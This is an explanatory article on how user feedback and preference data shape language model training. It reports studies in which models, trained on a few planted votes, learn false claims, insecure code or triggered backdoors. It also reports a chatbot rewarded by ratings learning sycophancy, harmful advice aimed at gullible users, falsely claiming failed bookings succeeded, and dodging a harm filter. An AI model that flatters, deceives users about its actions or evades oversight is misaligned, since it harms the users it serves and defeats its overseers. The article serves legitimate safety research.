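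Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 false examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it assert a claim that contradicts its knowledge. This fits the ideal solution for preference-based fine-tuning, which multiplies the probability that the reference model already gave each answer. An answer that starts with a probability of one in ten needs a far smaller boost to become common than one that starts at one in a million. The experiment tested only one insecure pattern, so it does not show how easily other bad coding habits would spread.

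This is still the most worrying result. The code runs and does what the user asked for, so a programmer could easily miss the flaw. Producing the flaw also required no trigger at test time and no access to the training data.

The effects under DPO were far smaller. The model picked the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice tests, against 51% or 65% under KTO, though the paper's wording leaves unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase. Either way, the experiment shows that some effect can occur under DPO, not that the two methods are equally vulnerable. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the effects "comparable to KTO", and conclude in the abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* that the vulnerability does not depend on the training method.

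### Does the number of false votes matter, or their share?

In the news test, the model picked the planted headline 80.7% of the time when 200 examples in a dataset of 2,000 were false. With 100 false examples among 10,000 honest ones, it still did so 73% of the time, although the share of false examples had fallen from 10% to 1%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the absolute number of false votes.

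The proposed explanation is that the false votes all support the same claim, so their effects on the model's weights add up. An honest vote about cooking rice or debugging a program changes the weights in an unrelated direction, so it does almost nothing to cancel the false votes' effects.

An idealised calculation shows how much further a few false votes can move a model than many honest ones. Suppose a model has a million adjustable weights and each vote moves it a distance of 1. A hundred false votes in the same direction move it by 100. Ten thousand honest votes in random directions typically move it only about 0.1 along the false votes' direction, because each has a tiny component in that direction and these components largely cancel. Real updates are not random and often overlap. Hillel and colleagues did not measure the directions, so their proposed mechanism fits the results but remains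 a hypothesis.

Larger experiments on other kinds of training data found the same pattern. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Models of every size wrote gibberish after a trigger when the training data included 250 false documents, but 100 were not enough at any size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

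The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of false examples again largely determined success, whether the training set also contained 1,000 or 100,000 harmless examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern.

Both experiments trained models to imitate text rather than to favour one answer over another, so neither used preference data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive a developer's later safety training.

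In the fine-tuning experiment, the harmless examples that increased a hundredfold in number were ordinary instructions unrelated to the attack. There were always as many of the most relevant examples, in which the model refused a harmful request that lacked the trigger, as false examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data does not dilute the attack, but not whether more data on the same subject would.

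This distinction largely reconciles the experiments with the theory. The argument that an attacker needs a certain share of the data assumes that the honest labels train the model away from the attacker's target. If the honest data does not cover the trigger or the invented animal, the attacker has hardly any opposing training to offset.

Suppose one user casts 100 false votes for a claim, and one in every thousand honest votes opposes it. With 10,000 honest votes, 10 oppose the claim, and the false votes outnumber them ten to one. With a million, 1,000 oppose it, and the ratio is reversed. If the claim is about an invented animal that nobody else asks about, no votes oppose it however large the dataset becomes. On this account, the effect depends on the false votes' share of all votes on the same subject. When nobody else votes on the subject, that share is always 100%, so only the absolute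 number of false votes can make a difference.

If the explanation is right, false claims about popular subjects should be harder to plant in a large system than false claims about obscure ones. None of these experiments tested this by holding the false votes constant and adding honest votes on the same subject. The financial news test used real organisations, but its honest feedback came from a general dataset that probably included few votes against those headlines.

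Rando and Tramèr concluded in 2023 that the share of false data matters more than the number of false examples, but their experiment could not separate the two, because the dataset size never changed and a higher share always meant a higher number. Two passes with 3% false data exposed their language model to more triggered prompts than one pass with 5% did, yet produced a weaker backdoor. However, the second pass repeated the same prompts, which may not have the same effect as adding new ones, and the reward model had also been trained on fewer false labels.

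The main uncertainty is whether a single user could have a similar effect on a large chatbot, which receives much more feedback. Two hundred false examples in a dataset of 2,000 are a tenth of the feedback, a far larger share than one person would contribute to a popular service. The news test with 10,000 honest examples comes closer, but the simulated user still supplied about 1% of the votes. These experiments have not shown that a hundred false votes would have an effect among millions.

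## What happens when ordinary users' feedback is used for training?

The best-documented case of user feedback going wrong in a large chatbot involved no known attacker. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

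### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. Each signal's weight determines how strongly it influences training.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks the thumbs signal probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

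The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the small number of users who tried the update preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

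Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the model prolonged conversations and validated the user too much. But OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch the model because users had reacted well.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try updates early. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

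In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The A/B test suggests this will be difficult, because users returned more often to the sycophantic version, so a measure based on return visits would have scored it higher too.

### How reward weights can tip the balance

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank answer 1 point higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. The frank answer's overall lead is then

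lead = (primary weight × 1) − (thumbs weight × 1.5)

When the two signals are weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer's combined score is 0.25 higher than the flattering answer's. With equal weights of 0.5, it is 0.25 lower. Under the ideal solution to the RLHF objective with β at 0.1, this change in weights would move the odds of a frank answer over a flattering one from about twelve times the reference model's odds to about a twelfth of them. This would happen without any new votes or any change in the scores from either signal.

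Similar arithmetic explains how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. Suppose the frank answer starts 1 point ahead and each of three changes cuts its lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves it 0.6 ahead, but all three together put it 0.2 behind. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI has not published its real figures.

The incident therefore resulted from a bias shared across users' ratings and from the weight OpenAI's engineers gave those ratings. It does not show that a handful of votes changed GPT-4o. If 60% of ratings favour flattery, collecting more ratings or deleting a few would not change that share much.

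### What OpenAI did not establish

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have played a part. Measuring each change's contribution would have required retraining the model with one change left out at a time, and the company reported no such experiment. It did not publish the weights, the number of ratings or a description of the primary signal. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

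Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account. They report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But the same article quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. If that version was already sycophantic, the April changes cannot be the only cause.

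OpenAI had already used thumbs ratings in training before the April update. In its first post, the company describes them as one way it teaches its models to apply its principles. The update added a separate reward signal based on these ratings, but OpenAI does not explain in either post how this differed from earlier uses.

### A controlled test at Meta

Meta has published an experiment that isolates the effect of one such weight. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether Meta AI chatbot users would mark an answer with a heart. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

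The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The heart signal had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta applied each signal to its own set of prompts instead of adding up the scores for each answer, but the weight still determined how strongly the model was trained to get hearts.

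In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. Both versions scored worse on helpfulness and safety than the version trained without the heart signal, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight. Han and colleagues nevertheless summarise the result as an increase in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

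The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the team optimized too aggressively for hearts, the model began ending answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart signal also penalized justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Removing examples of these refusals from the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the safety signal to counteract the bias. OpenAI's primary signal had played a similar role until the April update weakened it.

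Only one weight differed between the versions, so this is better causal evidence than OpenAI's account of its own failure. However, it concerns hearts and tone, and Meta did not report a test for sycophancy.

### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

Users may also approve of answers that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a coordinated plot against them, or wrote one message after another for a user to send to a romantic partner.

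In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. But among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. The pattern held across all subject areas, so it does not arise merely because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

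Someone who wants agreement may give higher ratings in general, so the comparison does not show that the same person would have preferred a risky answer to a better one. Waiting longer before asking for a rating might not help. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had apparently acted on false beliefs endorsed by Claude still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

### Targeting 2% of users

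In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that when a few users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users, everyone else's feedback may not outweigh theirs.

The researchers simulated each user with a language model, which rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for this in most settings and GPT-4o-mini in one. The chatbot was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it behaved well in nearly all cases before training. In each round, it held a batch of conversations. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on them with KTO. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

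At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win a good rating from them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- In conversations resembling therapy, the model encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users wanted to hear that such behaviour was fine.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded.
- It played down the dangers when users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling.
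- It agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same training.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic, with as few as 2% of users gameable. Each conversation began with a short user profile, like the notes a chatbot with memory keeps. It described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the gameable users while giving appropriate advice to the rest. Users who differed only in their described character traits received different advice.

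In a version where half the users were gameable, the only clue in the profile was that they liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target them even faster, although the profile did not mention gullibility. In another version, both groups opened with the same messages, so the model had to infer during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

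The majority's votes offered little protection because they were mostly on conversations that the model could distinguish from those with gullible users. When a profile described a gullible user, nearly all the relevant votes supported the harmful behaviour. Similarly, in the earlier poisoning experiments, no honest user had voted on the invented animal. When the model could not distinguish the groups, some harmful advice reached users who disliked it, and their low ratings discouraged the behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the share of gameable users to matter more in that case.

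The training procedure may also have magnified the minority's influence. The published algorithm ranks all conversations in a round together and keeps the top 6.25% as positive examples. If harmful conversations with the gameable 2% of users received the highest ratings, they could have made up almost a third of those examples. The same group also gave consistent feedback in every round, which is far more than two or three stray votes.

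### Why average ratings can hide the problem

Suppose most users rate answers 7 out of 10 on average, while the gameable 2% rate sound advice 3 and harmful encouragement 9. If the model switches from sound advice to harmful encouragement for only that 2%, the overall average rises from 6.92 to 7.04. A developer who saw only the average would conclude that the model had improved.

Reading a sample of conversations might not reveal the change either. A reviewer who read 50 at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. The chance would be higher on a general-purpose chatbot, because most conversations there are not about personal problems.

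Standard benchmarks also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, whose questions lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Mixing safety data into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when that data made up 75% of the mix.

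Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting it led the model to switch from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to talking users out of booking, a form of deception that was harder for the filter to detect.

Even a tiny share of users can be many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025 and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o learned to single out such users.

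### What the simulation leaves uncertain

No real person rated an answer in these experiments. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that turn out well for the user. They argue that the result matters if a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. The ratings of Claude make that plausible but do not show how large the minority is.

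The simulated feedback was also much richer than real feedback. The researchers had a score for every answer and picked the extremes, while users of Meta's chatbot put hearts on only about one message in a thousand. At that rate, a million messages yield about 1,000 hearts, and 2% of users would typically supply 20 of them. The ratings were also the only reward in these experiments, whereas developers combine user ratings with other reward signals, which may penalize the behaviour that a minority rewards. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to target a small group, but not how often commercial training produces this result.

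### What public votes reward

Companies rarely release their users' ratings, but researchers can examine public preference data. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven public datasets without deciding in advance which traits to look for. The researchers converted both answers in each pair into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then broke these differences into recurring contrasts, such as whether an answer uses emojis. A language model described each contrast in words.

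Finally, the team estimated how much each trait changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. The table lists some of the effects in percentage points.

| Source of votes | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
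| Anthropic's public data | Advice without clarifying questions (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement (+10) | – |

These are correlations, so a trait may win votes because of something else that tends to accompany it. Raters for Community Alignment seem to dislike answers about sustainability, yet 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues think the raters marked these answers down because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic even where it is relevant.

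Arena's votes against refusals conflict with the preferences in Anthropic's data. In the clearest examples, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. This is partly because Arena's visitors judge the answers to their own prompts, so the people voting on a harmful request are the ones who made it. Inviting more visitors would not remove this bias, because they would also judge the answers to their own harmful requests.

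The researchers trained a reward model on Arena's votes and tested whether it could pick out the safe answer in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It did so 8.9% of the time, while guessing would have scored 25%. They then flipped the labels on the 1,000 comparisons that most strongly showed the preference against refusals. A model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other areas.

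This experiment is evidence for two of the three claims about sensitivity. Many voters with a shared preference made the reward model unsafe, and changing a fairly small, carefully chosen set of labels reversed much of the damage. The experiment does not show what would happen if 1,000 randomly chosen labels were wrong. The team also did not use the corrected reward model to train a language model.

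Flipping the same kind of label also moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on Arena's leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Training on data from Arena can also teach a model what Arena's visitors tend to ask and like. In an experiment for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. An AI judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 23.5% of the time with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were slightly lower with Arena data, at 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%, compared with 66.5% with none.

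The models learned by imitating example answers rather than from votes, so the experiment does not measure the effect of preference labels. Part of the gain may come from repeated questions, since 7.3% of the prompts the researchers received through Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month.

### Whose ratings reach the training data

People who rate answers are not a random sample of users, and they rate some kinds of conversation more than others. At Meta, heart reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what the company calls "AI bonding", and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues then made examples with hearts 10% of the reward model's training data, about a hundred times their share of ordinary traffic. Without this step, the reward model would have had few positive examples to learn from, but the step also gave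 much more weight to reactions from a narrow set of conversations.

Software developers are overrepresented among Arena's visitors, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In one public sample of 33,000 conversations from the site, dozens of questions mention Star Trek and none mentions Chaucer.

A small group of users can dominate the ratings without trying to manipulate them. Suppose 10% of users enjoy flattery and rate 5% of the answers they receive, while the other 90% prefer plain answers but rate only 0.1%. If everyone receives the same number of answers, the first group gives about 85% of the ratings. Meta's figure of one heart per thousand messages is not enough to tell whether this happens, because a thousand hearts could have come from a thousand users or from fifty.

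The mix of raters can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude's rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not determine why. One possibility is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Training on thumbs ratings would then reward different behaviour from one year to the next, even if the weight given to the ratings never changed.

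In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, wrote that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in training after pretraining, and that developers now often supplement it with synthetic data based on written principles for how a model should behave. They did not say how much of the human feedback comes from ordinary users rather than paid raters.

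## How does the rule for combining preferences change the result?

Even when every vote is honest and careful, the answer a model learns to prefer depends on how the developer combines the votes. Return to the question about cooked rice, this time with three possible answers: A is one line long, B is a paragraph and C runs to five paragraphs. Three of five raters like brevity and rank the answers A, B, C. The other two want some detail and rank them B, C, A. If every rater votes on every pair, the results are:

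| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 |
| A against C | 3 to 2 |
| B against C | 5 to 0 |

A beats both B and C, but wins only 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these 15 votes puts B first, 0.305 points ahead of A. If the developer deletes C and fits the model again, A leads B by 0.405 points, even though the votes between A and B are the same.

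Fine-tuning magnifies the difference. With β at 0.1, the ideal RLHF solution multiplies the odds of writing B rather than A by about 21. Without C in the data, it shifts the odds towards A instead.

### Why Bradley-Terry follows average win rates

Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys its use in fine-tuning and gives a short proof of the example's result. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. For B, the fitted model predicts 58% against A and 82% against C. The actual votes were 40% and 100%, so both predictions are wrong, but the predicted and actual rates both average 70%. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores must rank the answers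 by their actual average win rates.

Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority likes best. Two of the five raters rank A last, but none of them rank B last. Critics object that the rule favours bland answers.

The proof assumes unlimited votes and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models have neither, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

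### How often raters compare each pair

The proof also depends on how the developer chooses the pairs. Suppose A against B receives w times as many votes as each of the other pairs, still split 3 to 2 in A's favor. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. B's overall win rate becomes (0.4w + 1) / (w + 1), which falls to 60% when w is 2. If w is above 2, the Bradley-Terry model puts A first.

The frequency of each pair therefore acts as a hidden weight on the votes. This weight depends on which answers the language model happened to generate and which of them the developer paired up, so the raters don't choose it.

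Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If the example also included three paraphrases of A, and raters split evenly between the versions, each version of A would win 54% of its comparisons and B would win 52%, because a smaller share of B's comparisons would be against C. Halpern and colleagues expect this to happen often, since language models tend to write the same answer in many slightly different ways. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer must then decide how to measure similarity.

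Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the example, A would then win both of its comparisons, B would win one and C none, so A would rank first. Ranking answers by how many other answers they beat is called the Copeland rule. It treats a 3-to-2 result the same as a 5-to-0 one, so changing one vote on a close pair can reverse the label.

### Differences between raters that the data leaves out

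In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but does not reach the reward model, such as who the rater is, what instructions they followed or whether they were tired. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs combines votes across all such differences by Borda count.

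Suppose a chatbot advises school students on applying to college, and 80% of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. If the information gives each poorer student 10 points of benefit and takes 1 point from everyone else by annoying them, including it adds an average of 1.2 points per user. Yet 80% of the votes go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

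The Borda count does not account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that its ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit if people's reactions vary in the same way around the average for every answer. Reactions to the grant information vary far more than reactions to most other content, so the two rankings don't match. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they do not conclude that stronger feelings should always count for more.

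Their proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In the rice example, A's range would be wide because it is the best answer for three raters and the worst for two. The developer can then examine answers with wide ranges, or cautiously give each answer a score near the bottom of its range.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's public data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the version of their method that assigns a probability to each of several possible scores.

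| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since using the average of the range did worse than an ordinary reward model. Cautious scoring also has a drawback that this test could not reveal. It penalizes any answer people disagree about, so it would rank the grant information even lower. A wide range also does not show whether raters hold different values or make mistakes.

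### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
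- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count breaks the second condition. Suppose the two raters who want detail move C to the bottom, ranking the answers B, A, C. The vote between A and B is still 3 to 2, but A now wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. A has overtaken B only because two raters changed their opinion of C.

Deciding each pair by majority meets the second condition but may not produce a ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

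Even under Arrow's theorem, some datasets cause no trouble. If each rater has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it, an odd number of raters can never produce a cycle. The theorem also does not establish how many votes it takes to reverse a result. It applies only to rules that turn individual rankings into a single ranking, so a developer can avoid it by asking raters how strongly they feel or by letting the model vary its answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes using a randomised voting rule called maximal lotteries for fine-tuning, and cites a 2020 proof that it is the only such rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions.

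### When a reward model overrules a unanimous vote

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tested reward learning against two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank one answer above another whenever every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to match the majority's ranking whenever the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking that the model can represent.

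In the rice example, the majority ranks the answers A, B, C, so a Bradley-Terry fit that puts B first fails the second standard. The fit meets the first standard as long as each answer's score can be set independently of the others. Ge and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry fit can fail both standards when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, even if raters compare every pair equally often.

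In an example based on their proof, each answer has two features. Three raters weight the features (1, 1) and two weight them (−1, 0). The first three raters rank the answers (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in that order, and the other two rank them in reverse. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight of zero.

If we add a near-copy of each answer and place the copy of the last one at (−0.01, 0.02), all five raters prefer this copy to the original by 0.01 points each. The fitted reward ranks the copy lower because its first feature is slightly worse and the second feature has very little weight. The large disagreements about the other answers determine the weights, and a unanimous vote about a tiny difference barely affects them.

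Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a limited budget, with more going to directions in which many comparisons point or answers differ a lot. They proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. They restored unanimity for weighted sums in an idealised case where comparisons cover all directions evenly and the answers in every pair differ by the same amount, but majority consistency could still fail.

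These proofs show that bad datasets exist, but not that they are common. Full agreement among many raters is also rare, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result mainly to training with a few written principles, treating each principle as a voter. An answer could then earn a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both standards. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that a weighted sum can place there without contradicting a unanimous vote. They present the rule as theory and did not try to outperform RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violates the two standards less often than Bradley-Terry on both synthetic and real preference data, but it is also limited to weighted sums.

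### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of a rule by its distortion:

distortion = best achievable average satisfaction / average satisfaction under the rule

Each person assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))), where u(x) is the person's value for answer x and s measures how reliably votes follow values. Distortion is calculated for the worst case over all possible populations, so a distortion of 3 means that the rule may deliver only a third of the value that was possible.

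If each person votes once, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.5 when s is 5. The reason is that different populations can produce identical votes. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. With s at 5, every pair splits almost exactly 50–50. The special answer gives an average of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but nothing in the votes identifies it.

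Without a KL penalty, the Borda count has a distortion of at least about s when s is large, which is roughly twice the minimum. With the penalty, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO grows exponentially with s. The proof uses a case where a tiny minority determines the outcome.

Suppose 99.9% of people value answer X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 0.1% value only Y, at 1. With s at 10, X beats Z in 0.06% of comparisons and Y beats Z in 0.10%. If Z appears more than about 1,100 times as often as X or Y, comparisons with Z determine the scores, and Y scores above X. This matters only if the model can't learn to write Z. If the reference model almost never writes Z, the KL penalty effectively limits the model to X and Y, and RLHF favors Y, even though Y is worth a hundredth as much as X on average.

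Such lopsided sampling is extreme. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can perform when the compared answers come from the reference model, which would rule out this mismatch. They also note that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its rankings may depend on which pairs it shows as well as on the votes.

### Rules based on pairwise majorities

A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of being chosen. The probabilities are set so that raters prefer its answer to one chosen any other way at least half the time, on average. If one answer beats every rival, the lottery always picks it, so in the rice example it picks A. If majorities form a cycle, it divides the probability among several answers. In an experiment in *Jackpot!*, a language model trained on cyclic preferences among three colours learned to name each about a third of the time.

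Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole language model. Developers train a preference model that predicts which of two answers people would choose, without reducing each answer to one score. The language model then learns to write answers that do well against the strongest possible opponent, usually by playing against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion, regardless of whether there is a KL penalty or how the developer samples the pairs.

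A rule can have low distortion and still be sensitive to a few votes. The table shows what happens in the rice example when one of the five raters changes their ranking.

| Change | Borda count | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | A |
| One B, C, A rater switches to A, B, C | A | A |
| One A, B, C rater switches to B, A, C | B | B |
| One A, B, C rater switches to C, A, B | B | A 60%, B 20%, C 20% |

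One rater can change the outcome under either rule, but each rule requires a different rater to make a different change. In this example, a larger group doesn't make one rule more sensitive than the other. With 500 raters in the original proportions, reversing the order of A and B takes 51 flipped votes on that pair under both rules, but the flips must go in opposite directions.

Maximal lotteries can also change abruptly. If A beats B by 251 votes to 249 and both beat C, the lottery always picks A. If two of A's votes switch to B, it always picks B. This does limited damage because people were almost evenly divided between A and B. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) cites a general result that a small change in the votes can greatly alter the chosen probabilities, but the new choice performs about as well as the old one.

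A KL penalty smooths out these jumps. For two answers, where a share p of people prefers A, the ideal solutions multiply the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by

Nash learning: e^((p − 0.5)/τ)
RLHF: (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where τ is the strength of the penalty in Nash learning. Set both penalties to 0.1 and suppose that A's share rises from 98 to 99 votes in 100. The odds grow by about 11% under Nash learning and more than a thousandfold under RLHF. When the share rises from 50 to 51 votes, they grow by about 11% and 49%. The two penalties are not in the same units, so the sizes are not directly comparable, but the pattern is. One vote has the same proportional effect at any margin under Nash learning, while under RLHF it has a far larger effect when people nearly all agree.

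Nash learning is therefore less sensitive to stray votes on one-sided pairs, where Bradley-Terry scores are most fragile. It has no such advantage when a subject has few votes, because its preference model must also generalise from the available labels. Adding exact copies of an answer does not affect its maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding copies that differ even slightly can.

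### Raters who misreport their preferences

The Borda count gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. Suppose the two raters who want detail truly prefer B, then A, then C. If they vote honestly, A wins. If they both rank C above A instead, the votes match the original example and B wins.

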